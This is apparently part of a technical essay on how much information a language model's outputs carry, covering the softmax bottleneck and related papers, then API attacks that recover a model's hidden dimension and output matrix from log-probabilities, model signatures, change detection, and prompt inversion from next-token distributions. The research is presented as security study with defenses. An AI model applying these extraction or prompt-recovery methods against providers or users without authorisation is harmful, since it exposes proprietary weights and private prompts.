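Zheng and Meister call human behavior slow because its information rate is tiny compared with that of the senses. They estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, or roughly 270 bits per second per cell. Rounding this to 1 billion and dividing by 10 bits per second for behavior gives a ratio of 100 million to one. The larger number is a capacity and the smaller one is a rate that people achieve, so part of the ratio may come from unused capacity. The same caveat applies to the ratio of 3,860 to 1 between a final hidden state and a token.

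Using QwQ-32B's 1.27 bits instead of the 16.97-bit ceiling would widen that ratio to about 52,000 to 1. But ordinary text also puts less information into the state. At under 2.4 bits per token, a plain English prompt would need more than 27,000 tokens, rather than 3,860, before it could fill a final hidden state.

A text-only model also has no equivalent of the eye. If it reads a 10,000-token document and writes a 500-token answer, it receives at most about 24,000 bits and emits about 635, using QwQ-32B's figure for the answer. The ratio of input to output is less than 40 to 1, far below a person's.

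## The softmax bottleneck

Llama-3.1-8B computes the 128,256 scores in its logit vector from only 4,096 numbers, so it can't set the scores independently of one another. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. It limits which probability distributions a model can produce but, despite the name, doesn't necessarily lose any information about the model's state.

### One number and three tokens

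Suppose a model's final hidden state is a single number h, so d = 1. Its vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with output weights 1, 0 and −1. The scores are then h, 0 and −h, and the softmax gives B the probability

p(B) = 1 / (e^h + 1 + e^(−h)).

The sum of e^h and e^(−h) is smallest at h = 0, where it equals 2. B's probability therefore never exceeds one third.

| h | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
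| −2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

Better layers underneath would not help, because they only change h. Changing the temperature doesn't help either, since dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as changing h.

If B is the right continuation half the time, and A and C a quarter of the time each, the model does best with h = 0, which makes all three equally probable. Its average loss is then 1.58 bits per token, compared with 1.5 for the true probabilities. The difference is small, but training can't remove it while the weights stay at 1, 0 and −1.

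The model's probabilities also satisfy p(A) × p(C) = p(B)² at every value of h. Taking logarithms gives a linear equation, log p(A) + log p(C) = 2 log p(B), and the probabilities of larger models satisfy many such equations.

### The rank theorem

Zhilin Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved the general case in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. (A different Yang measured branching factors.) Language models at the time were mostly recurrent networks with a hidden dimension of a few hundred, but the proof uses only the output layer, so it also covers transformers.

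Suppose N contexts could come before the next token. Let A be the matrix with one row per context and one column per token, where each entry is the logarithm of the true probability that the token follows the context. Yang and colleagues assume that no true probability is zero, because zero has no logarithm.

The model's logits for the N contexts form a matrix of the same shape. This matrix is the product H Wᵀ, where H is an N × d matrix whose rows are the model's final hidden states for those contexts, and Wᵀ is the output matrix W with its rows and columns swapped.

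The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. Every row of H Wᵀ is a weighted sum of the same d vectors, the columns of W, so the rank of H Wᵀ is at most d, no matter how many contexts and tokens there are.

Normalization can raise this limit by one. The softmax turns the logit z_i into the log-probability z_i − log Σ exp(z_j), and the subtracted number is the same for every token in a row. Each row of log-probabilities is therefore a row of logits plus a multiple of a row of ones, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

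If the true matrix A has rank above d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, whatever its weights. Adding a constant to a row of logits does not change the probabilities, so many logit matrices give the true distribution. Yang and colleagues also proved that if d is at least the smallest rank among these matrices, a sufficiently flexible network can match the true distribution in every context.

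Suppose a language has three tokens and three contexts, and each context gives a different token probability 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its matrix A has rank 3, but a model with d = 1 can reach only rank 2, so it cannot match all three distributions. A model with d = 2 can match them if its three weight vectors are the corners of an equilateral triangle centered at the origin, each at distance 1 from it, and its hidden state is 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) times the corner of the favored token. The softmax then gives exactly 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

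*Sigsoftmax* (Kanai et al., 2018) traced the limit to the exponential function. The softmax exponentiates each score and the logarithm undoes this, so each token's log-probability is its score minus a term shared by all tokens. The log-probability vectors a model can output therefore lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is at most 4,097 dimensions out of 128,256, so its log-probabilities satisfy at least 124,159 independent linear equations in every context.

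According to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025), logits remain low-dimensional over longer sequences of tokens, not just for the next token. Outsiders can also use this low dimensionality to infer d from a deployed system, as the forum post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* explains.

### King, woman, queen, man

With real words, equations of this kind can have odd effects. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (2023) gives the example of four words whose weight vectors form a parallelogram, as the vectors of "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" roughly do. The vector for "king" plus the vector for "woman" then equals the vector for "queen" plus the vector for "man", so the scores add up in the same way, and

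p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man).

Suppose the next word is almost certainly "king" or "woman", each with a probability near 1/2. The model can't output that distribution. If both words had probabilities above 1/4, the product on the left would exceed 1/16. The product on the right would have to match it, so "queen" and "man" would need a combined probability above 1/2, and the total would exceed 1.

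This limit is strict only if the word vectors form an exact parallelogram, and learned vectors do so only approximately. A hidden state that points along the discrepancy can therefore still separate the pairs, though it may have to be large. When word vectors share directions, the words' scores are also linked, so raising one word's score raises the scores of others, an effect known as token entanglement.

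### Whether language has a high rank

The theorem matters only if the true matrix A has a rank above d + 1. Yang and colleagues could not prove that it does, because nobody knows the true probabilities of a natural language. They called it a hypothesis and argued for it partly on the grounds that the next word depends heavily on context. "Korea" often follows "North" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also argued that if the rank were low, adding and subtracting a few hundred basic patterns could produce the next-word probabilities for every text, and there are no candidates for such patterns in linguistics.

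Neither argument gives a number. The second also applies less strongly to current models, whose hidden dimensions range from about two thousand to over sixteen thousand.

Rank is a blunt measure because it counts the independent directions in a matrix regardless of their size. Adding a tiny random amount to every entry of a low-rank matrix almost always gives it full rank, although the probabilities hardly change. So if the true rank were 100,000, a model with d = 4,096 would have to be wrong somewhere, but its errors could still be too small to notice.

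### The mixture of softmaxes

Yang and colleagues' remedy was to average several softmaxes. From each context, their model computes K hidden vectors and K weights that sum to one. It applies the same output matrix and softmax to each vector, then takes the weighted average of the K distributions. The logarithm of this average does not reduce to a linear expression in the scores, so the limit of d + 1 no longer applies. Averaging the K vectors before a single softmax would not remove the limit, because the average is still a vector with d entries.

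In the three-token model, a single softmax can give A and C equal probabilities only when h = 0, and B then gets a third. An equal mixture of two softmaxes, one with h = 4 and one with h = −4, gives A and C about 49 percent each and B under 2 percent.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" measured the rank by running trained models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and stacking the log-probabilities from every position into a matrix. The ordinary softmax model had d = 400, and its matrix had rank 400. The mixture of softmaxes had d = 280, and its matrix had rank 9,981.

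The mixture also predicted the text better. Researchers report this as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average code length in bits, so lower is better. The following table converts the perplexities to bits per word. All the mixtures have d = 280, which kept the models comparable in size.

| Model | Rank | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, d = 400 | 400 | 58.95 | 5.88 |
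| Mixture of 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 | 5.87 |
| Mixture of 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 | 5.84 |
| Mixture of 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 | 5.82 |
| Mixture of 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 | 5.81 |
| Mixture of 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 | 5.81 |

Yang and colleagues read the correlation between rank and perplexity as strong support for their theory. The first two rows support it less, because the rank rose sixteenfold but the gain was under 0.01 bits. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, since the narrower vectors may have hurt the mixtures' performance, but it doesn't suggest that the ordinary model was losing much because of its limited rank.

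On a larger dataset of a billion words, the mixture lowered perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10, or about 0.2 bits per word. When the model predicted characters instead of words, the vocabulary was too small for the rank limit to matter, and the mixture brought no improvement, as expected from the theory.

Other researchers changed the output function instead. Kanai and colleagues multiply each exponential by a second increasing function of the score, which adds no parameters. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) applies learned increasing functions to the scores. Most language models still use a single output matrix and an ordinary softmax. The mixture of 15 softmaxes made training two to three times slower.

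### Tokens that can never come first

In the three-token model, B is never the single most probable token. It ties with A and C at h = 0, and at any other value A or C is ahead. Apart from that tie, a routine that always picks the most probable token would never emit B, and a one-token report would carry at most 1 bit instead of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

This is because B's weight, 0, is the average of the other two, 1 and −1. B's score is therefore the average of their scores and can't exceed the larger one. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If a token's weight vector lies strictly inside the region spanned by the other tokens' vectors (their convex hull), some other token always has a higher score. A mixture of softmaxes can't make such a token the most probable. Within each softmax, its probability is at most a weighted average of the others' probabilities, and this bound also holds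 for the mixture. Applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't help either, because it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

Many output layers also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score, which can help. If the toy model adds 2 to B's score, B's probability reaches 79 percent at h = 0.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, analyze the problem in terms of rankings. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 ways. With d = 2 and no bias, a model can produce only 12 of these rankings, and changing the weights changes which 12 but not how many. A token can never come first if the model can't produce any of the rankings that put it first.

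To find such tokens in real models, Grivas and colleagues combined a fast search with a slow exact test. For each token, the search starts from a hidden state equal to the token's own weight vector. If another token scores higher there, the search reflects the state across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. If every attempt fails, the exact test uses linear programming to check whether any hidden state satisfies the linear inequalities that would give the token the highest score.

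A search for unreachable tokens found none in seven language models, including GPT-2, and needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens, and all 13 came from one family of 32 models with d = 512. Most of those tokens were single characters or fragments, and only two were word stems. One of these, "erecti", appeared in misspellings and rare clinical terms.

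In this respect the bottleneck barely narrows the channel. Removing 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 would reduce the maximum information per token by about 0.02 bits.

The small numbers make sense geometrically. On a line, every point except the two at the ends lies between others. With more dimensions, a point is less likely to be surrounded. Grivas and colleagues expect random weights for 10,000 tokens to leave no token unreachable once d exceeds about 30, and current models have thousands of dimensions.

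The test by Grivas and colleagues assumes that the hidden state can be any vector whose entries lie between −100 and 100. They note that the layers below may never produce the state that would rank a rare token first. The output matrix can therefore allow a token to rank first even when it is practically impossible for the model to choose it.

### What a low rank costs in practice

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured how much the rank of the output layer affects prediction. They froze everything below the output layer in trained models of several sizes, then trained new output layers on about 150 million tokens. Each new output matrix was the product of two thinner matrices, which caps its rank at a chosen value.

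Perplexity became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, and this threshold was roughly the same for the small and large models alike. Above it, the output layer does not seem to limit performance much. Even Llama-3.2-1B, a small model by current standards, has d = 2,048.

Godey and colleagues also estimated the rank of language directly. They counted which token followed each sequence of four tokens in several collections of text, arranged the probabilities in a matrix, and calculated how well matrices of lower rank could approximate it. The error fell by half at a rank of 1,000 to 2,000, but became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000, for vocabularies of 30,000 and 50,000 tokens.

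This supports the high-rank hypothesis, though the method probably overstates the rank. A sequence of four tokens that occurs once in the data gets a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, even if many continuations were possible. Such rows with the 1 in different columns are never weighted sums of one another, so sparse counts alone raise the rank.

A rank of 10,000 and a threshold of 1,000 are compatible, because a model can still predict well with a poor approximation of the matrix. When Godey and colleagues restricted the output layer of a model with about a billion parameters, the loss grew slowly as the approximation worsened. Performance began to drop only when the error passed about 60 percent of the size of the matrix.

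One reason may be that the probabilities that matter most are the easiest to get right. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, proved that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. The errors would then fall mainly on unlikely tokens. Basri and Jacobs question whether the bottleneck significantly limits the capabilities of large language models.

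### The top token needs only two dimensions

Godey and Artzi (2026) give a short proof in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to make any token the most probable, with any probability between 1/V and 1. Suppose the tokens' weight vectors are different points on a circle of radius 1. A hidden state that points in the direction of one token's vector makes that token the most probable. If the state has length zero, every token has probability 1/V. As the state grows, the chosen token's probability rises continuously toward 1, so each value in between is reached at some length.

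The proof relies on choosing W freely, so it doesn't imply that a given trained matrix can put every token first, as the 13 translation models show. It also assumes exact arithmetic. With 128,256 tokens evenly spaced on one circle, neighboring vectors are so close that giving one token a probability of 90 percent would require a state more than two billion times as long as a weight vector. The scores of neighboring tokens would differ by about one part in a billion, which is too small a difference for 16-bit numbers, since they keep at most four significant digits. With thousands of dimensions, the directions are much further apart and this problem disappears.

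A low dimension doesn't prevent a model from choosing the right token, so Godey and Artzi looked for its drawbacks in training. After each prediction, training computes a correction for each of the V token scores. The correction is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token actually came next. Multiplying these V corrections by Wᵀ leaves d numbers, which are all the layers below receive.

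In the toy model, training can leave a poor prediction uncorrected. Suppose h = 0 and the next token is B. The corrections for A, B and C are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying by the weights 1, 0 and −1 gives 1/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 0, so the layers below receive no correction, although the model gave B only a third of the probability. The output weights don't change either, because their correction is proportional to h, which is 0.

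Godey and Artzi measured the part of the correction that disappears in this way for five families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, and found that it has 95 to 99 percent of the length of the full correction. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the surviving part has between 14 and 31 percent of the original length. This agrees with their separate measure of how closely the surviving part aligns with the whole, which is mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. A random correction passing through the output matrix of Llama-3.1-8B would keep about 18 percent of its length, so trained output matrices seem to do little better than chance at preserving the corrections.

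### Two training experiments

To separate this problem from the limit on distributions, Godey and Artzi invented a trivial language in which every text repeats one symbol. A model only has to copy the last token, and by the circle argument two dimensions are enough for that. They trained models with d = 576 on 41 million tokens from this language. With 1,024 symbols the models learned the rule, but learning became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols, none of the learning rates they tried worked properly, although each symbol appeared about 300 times on average.

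The second experiment compared eight models, each trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. The models had the same layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, but each passed its final hidden state through a stage between 32 and 4,096 entries wide before computing the scores. The widest model matched the narrowest model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the text.

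Most of that improvement came at small widths, with average scores on a set of standard tests rising from 42.0 at a width of 32 to 50.4 at 1,024, and then only to 50.8 at 4,096. This fits the threshold of about 1,000 that Godey and colleagues found by a different method. The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from lost corrections, because a narrow stage also limits which distributions the model can produce. The repeated-symbol language is better evidence about lost corrections, though it is much less like real text.

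Mixtures of softmaxes don't solve the training problem, because the corrections still have to come back through the same d numbers, whatever function turns them into V scores. Godey and Artzi also tried three ways to reduce the loss without redesigning the output layer, and all three slowed training.

All of this concerns learning, when information passes from the text into the weights. It doesn't affect how much a trained model's outputs reveal about its state.

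### The state survives in the scores

For Llama-3.1-8B, working back from the scores z = Wh to the final hidden state means solving 128,256 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, only one hidden state fits the scores, and anyone who has W can calculate it as

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀz.

The logit vector then carries exactly as much information about the prompt as the hidden state does. In Ji and colleagues' terms, nothing about the hidden state is ineffable to a reader who sees every logit and knows W, because the conditional entropy of the state given the logits is zero.

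A reader can recover the state from probabilities almost as well as from scores. In the toy model, h equals log p(A) − log p(B), using natural logarithms. If A has probability 66.5 percent and B has 24.5 percent, their ratio is about 2.7, so h is about 1. The softmax can lose at most one dimension of the state, and only if moving the state in some direction raises every token's score equally. If all three toy weights were 1, for example, each probability would always be one third, and the reader could recover h only from the scores.

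Trained models seem to meet the condition on W. Yang and colleagues' softmax model with d = 400 produced log-probabilities of rank 400, which requires W to have rank at least 399. Rounding could still blur the result. In the smaller models that Godey and colleagues studied, the output matrix eventually began to stretch one direction of the hidden state far more than the rest, so differences along the other directions have only a small effect on the scores and are easier to lose to rounding.

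A character-level model with 100 characters and d = 400 can represent any next-character distribution, so it has no softmax bottleneck. But it computes only 100 scores from the 400 numbers in its final hidden state, so at least 300 dimensions of that state don't affect the output at that step.

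## Reading a deployed model's hidden dimension from its logits

In early 2024, two research groups measured the hidden dimension of commercial models with secret weights, using only the outputs of the models' APIs. Carlini and colleagues presented the method as an attack and looked for defenses. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, presented much the same method as a way for customers to check which model a provider is running. Both groups used the limit behind the softmax bottleneck, which is that a logit vector has V entries but a model's logit vectors vary in only d independent directions.

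### Counting directions

Suppose a model has hidden dimension d = 2 and three tokens, A, B and C, with output weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). C's logit is then always the sum of A's and B's. Three prompts that lead to the final hidden states (2, 1), (0, 4) and (3, −1) give the logit vectors (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (3, −1, 2).

An outsider sees only the logit vectors, not the weights or hidden states. The first two vectors point in different directions, but the third is 1.5 times the first minus 0.625 times the second. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two. All the vectors therefore lie in one plane, and the outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension d is 2.

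For a real model, Carlini and colleagues put the logit vectors from many prompts side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values. These measure how far the vectors extend along a series of perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. In the example they are about 6.6, 4.0 and 0. With more than d prompts, the first d singular values are well above zero. The rest would be exactly zero, but rounding makes them slightly larger, so the researchers look for the point where one singular value exceeds the next by the largest factor. With fewer than d prompts there is no such drop, because each new vector still adds a direction.

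Most interfaces return log-probabilities instead of logits, but subtracting each vector's average removes the difference.

### What the two studies found

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on open models, whose dimensions they could check.

| Model | True d | Measured d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
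| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

GPT-2 Small is the only model whose hidden dimension the method clearly missed. Its final hidden states, examined directly on 10,000 prompts, also varied in only 757 directions. All 768 directions appeared in 64-bit arithmetic, but about a dozen were much weaker than the others and had been lost to rounding at the lower precision. So the method measures the number of directions that a model uses strongly enough to survive rounding, which can be slightly less than d.

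With OpenAI's permission, they then measured the hidden dimensions of five of its models. They found 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two small models, and recovered the output matrices of both, up to a linear map (explained below), for under $20. A third small model, babbage-002, had 1,536. They also measured two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five numbers and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

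Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from it and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two. They argued that corrupted outputs can only add directions, so about 500 of them would make 4,096 look like 4,600.

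The upper limit of 4,650 is better supported than the guess. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and babbage-002 have hidden dimensions of 1,600 and 1,536, neither of which is a power of two. The measured range includes 4,608 (9 × 512), but that alone is no reason to prefer it.

Neither group received full logit vectors from OpenAI, so both reconstructed them from many queries that each returned only a few log-probabilities. This worked because a model computes nearly the same logits every time it receives the same prompt. A narrow interface therefore slows this process, but enough queries still recover the full vector. People can't be questioned this way because nobody can return a person to exactly the same state a few thousand times.

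### An output as wide as the state

Anyone who has W can calculate the final hidden state h from the logits. Someone without W can still recover h up to an invertible linear map that is unknown but the same for every prompt. Let W′ be a matrix of d linearly independent rows of W. The logits of the corresponding d tokens are z′ = W′h, and because W′ is invertible, z′ contains the same information as h in different coordinates. The other V − d logits add no information, because each is a fixed weighted sum of these d.

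Two prompts therefore give the same logit vector only if they lead to the same final hidden state, and an outsider could sort, compare or cluster the states without learning their original entries.

Carlini and colleagues proved that the logits cannot reveal the original coordinates of the hidden states. Someone could rotate all the hidden states inside a transformer and adjust its weights to match, and the outputs would stay the same for every prompt. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes about 8.4 million numbers to specify, and an outsider who sees only the logits lacks them. These numbers describe the model as a whole, so once the outsider has fixed a set of coordinates, no information about any particular state is missing.

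At this point in the computation, the output is as wide as the state. The 3,860-to-1 ratio between the state and the token comes entirely from the next step, when the sampling routine picks one token and discards the rest of the vector.

The hidden dimension measured from logits can overstate how much information they carry. One defense that Carlini and colleagues suggest is to append entries of random noise to the final hidden state before computing the logits. They used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, but the 256 extra dimensions carry no information about the prompt.

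### What the logits leave out

The method reaches only the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B computes 32,000 hidden states for a 1,000-token prompt, and the logit vector at the last position reveals only one of them to an outsider. The others affect that state only through many layers of nonlinear computation, which no single matrix can undo. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method even one layer down. Researchers have recovered much of a prompt from similar output vectors, but they had to train a separate decoder.

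The stolen output matrix is only a small part of the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, it holds less than 7 percent of the parameters. The hidden dimension d doesn't determine the total number of parameters either. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo had around 7 billion because most known models with d = 4,096 do, but they added that the number could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters for each token.

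### How providers responded

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in ways that made the method impossible or more expensive. The changes resembled defenses the researchers had proposed, such as refusing any request that both adjusts token scores and asks for log-probabilities. OpenAI had already removed a combination of settings in 2023 that had let users see log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt.

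Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the remaining routes being slow. They recommended leaving those routes open because access to log-probabilities lets customers notice unannounced changes to a model. They also thought that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor much.

Access has become patchier since then. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers, and found that 23 percent of the model endpoints it could reach returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. These included every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open models. Two months earlier, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) had called OpenAI the only major commercial provider that still allowed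 access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. That seems too strong if a few log-probabilities per token count as access.

Google's guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes a setting that returns up to 20 alternatives at each step. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that the setting worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. According to a reply in the thread, the 3.x models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

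OpenAI's newer models are inconsistent in which log-probabilities they return. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, active in March 2026, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned several alternatives per token. The same user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though not from its smaller version. For some other GPT-5 models, the expected error message was that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's, but it ignores their log-probability settings, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

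Each of the 20 log-probabilities gives at most one linear equation about the final hidden state, so in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B at least 4,076 of the 4,096 dimensions would remain undetermined. At 16 bits each, the 20 numbers take up 320 bits, and identifying the 20 tokens takes at most about 340 more. The total, at most about 660 bits, is about 1 percent of the state's nominal size but nearly 40 times the most a single token can carry.

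### Outputs that identify a model

Each model has its own output matrix, so its logit vectors lie in their own d-dimensional subspace. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that this subspace can identify the model. A logit vector from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a copy saved partway through training, fit that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

A forger can imitate this signature by collecting d logit vectors from a model and mixing them into new ones. The 2025 paper on signatures describes one that is harder to imitate. Nearly all current models rescale the last layer's vector to a standard length before computing the logits, which removes any information about its original length. The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, and the output matrix stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. In the example with d = 2, hidden states on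 a circle of radius 1 would give logit vectors on an ellipse within the plane. A forger who knew only the plane would almost always produce vectors that are not on the ellipse.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this with four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They forged the simpler signature by moving each model's outputs into the subspaces of the others, then measured the distance to each model's ellipse. The ellipse of the model that produced the output was always closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 7B from the checkpoint before it.

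Recovering the ellipse takes about d²/2 output vectors, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096. At September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough vectors from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost over $150,000, assuming its dimension equals their earlier upper bound of 4,650. The time needed to fit the ellipse grows as d⁶, and by a rough extrapolation it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They can't rule out a shortcut, so they call the signature forgery-resistant rather than forgery-proof.

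Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model using far less than a full vector of logits. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log-probabilities returned with it. They repeat this ten times, then compare the averages with those from an earlier date. On a benchmark of small changes to five open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that compare the models' output text.

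A deployed model's log-probabilities have to be averaged because they fluctuate. GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the prompt "x" varied around a steady mean for two weeks, probably because a request's arithmetic depends slightly on which chip runs it and which other requests run alongside it. This noise also limits how many bits a logit vector can carry about the prompt, since differences smaller than the noise are lost.

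In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model without using log-probabilities. They search for prompts at which two tokens tie for the highest score. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights is then enough to shift how often the model emits each token, which reveals the change. They found such prompts for most of the deployed models they tried, and detected changes about as well as the best methods that use log-probabilities. Most single tokens reveal little about the scores that produced them, but a token chosen at a near-tie can be very sensitive to those scores.

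### Whether a logit vector is a report

If the logits count as the model's output, then the output at each step carries all the information in the final hidden state, and the channel is not narrow. There are good reasons to count them. The network's computation ends with the logits, while the token also depends on a random draw and on settings that the user or provider can change without changing the network. Training also corrects the whole logit vector. On this view, the token is a small sample of the network's output, and calling it the output confuses the network with the product built around it.

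The user of that product, however, sees a token. Collecting logit vectors and computing their singular values is more like scanning a person's brain than listening to them speak. A scan can reveal a great deal about someone who is silent, and they may be unable to put any of it into words. Similarly, the signature in a logit vector identifies its model whatever the text is about.

It would also be odd to count every logit vector as a report about the model's state. A model produces one at each token, so it would be reporting on itself continuously even while writing out a recipe. Unlike a person's claim to be calm, which may be mistaken or a lie, a logit vector can't misstate the hidden state it is computed from.

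Part of the vector looks like an answer. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent. If the interface returns those numbers, the user learns more than a single "yes" would convey, and doesn't need to know W to read them. But the vector also has scores for "Tuesday" and 128,000 other tokens, which help an outsider reconstruct the hidden state but which no reader would take as part of the answer. A probability given to the nearest percent carries at most 6.7 bits, so counting it as a report widens the channel by only a few bits per question, far less than the size of the hidden state.

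The case for counting more of the vector would be stronger if a model could deliberately shape its own distribution or describe it correctly. Neither extraction study tests this, since both only measure vectors. The softmax bottleneck limits how freely a model could shape the vector, but choosing "heads" 70 percent of the time and "tails" 30 requires only that their two scores differ by about 0.85 and all the others stay low. Reading the log-probabilities would show whether a model had done this.

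One difficulty for a model describing its own output distribution is that later positions can't attend to the final hidden state. When the model writes "I was about 70 percent sure", it can't be reading that number from the vector it computed a moment earlier. It would have to recompute the number from the lower layers or produce a phrase that people often write in such places. Comparing the stated number with the actual log-probability would help distinguish these two cases. Where a provider no longer returns log-probabilities, an outsider has to estimate the probability by asking the same question many times, and 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

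## Recovering the prompt from hidden states and from output probabilities

The hidden dimension gives the number of independent values in a model's output at each step, but doesn't show what information they carry. Researchers have investigated this by giving a decoder only the next-token distributions or hidden states that a model computed from a prompt, and have recovered many prompts word for word. Their results also support an argument that everything about a language model's state can be put into words for a listener who has a copy of the model.

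### A prompt from one next-token distribution

A next-token distribution only has to predict one token, so it might keep no trace of earlier words that no longer matter. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 100 texts from Wikipedia by replacing one word in the first sentence with a synonym and comparing the model's distributions before and after, at increasing distances from the change. When each token is weighted by its probability, the measured difference can fade to zero with distance. But when the probabilities were stored at 16 bits each, some of the bits still differed far from the change. Much of the trace was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which a reader of the text never sees.

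To turn such traces back into words, they trained a decoder for Llama-2 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They cut the 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 slices and converted each slice into a vector. A small language model with 222 million parameters then took the 42 vectors as input, in place of words, and generated a prompt. They trained the decoder on 99 percent of a set of 2.33 million instructions of up to 64 tokens and held back the rest for testing.

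The decoder reproduced 26.6 percent of the test prompts exactly. Its token F1 score, which combines the share of its guessed tokens that were right with the share of the prompt's tokens that it guessed, was 77.8 out of 100. Most of the failed attempts therefore still contained many of the right words. For the chat version of the model, the figures were 23.4 percent and 75.8. A decoder given one text answer from the chat model instead of the probabilities had a token F1 score of 65.1 but reproduced no prompt exactly.

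Part of this success comes from the decoder's knowledge of what instructions usually look like. On prompts unlike its training data, it recovered far fewer of the base model's prompts, 10.5 percent for requests to write code and 6.3 percent for conversational requests. Asking the model to repeat its prompt sometimes worked better. The best of 20 handwritten requests got the base model to repeat 36.5 percent of the test prompts exactly, although Morris and colleagues picked that request after seeing the results. The same approach recovered none from the chat model.

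### Several distributions in a row

A single next-token distribution may reveal little about a part of the prompt that the model uses only later in its answer. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues therefore gave their decoder the distributions from several consecutive steps.

Full distributions for many steps would be too large to use, so they compressed each one. They subtracted one token's log-probability from all the others, which cancels the term that the softmax adds to every score, and kept the results for only about d tokens. This loses no information because logit vectors vary in only d directions. They kept 100 more than d, chosen at random, because some tokens have nearly redundant output weights. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a compressed distribution takes about 4,600 log-probabilities instead of 100,277,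 so 21 compressed steps take fewer log-probabilities than one full distribution.

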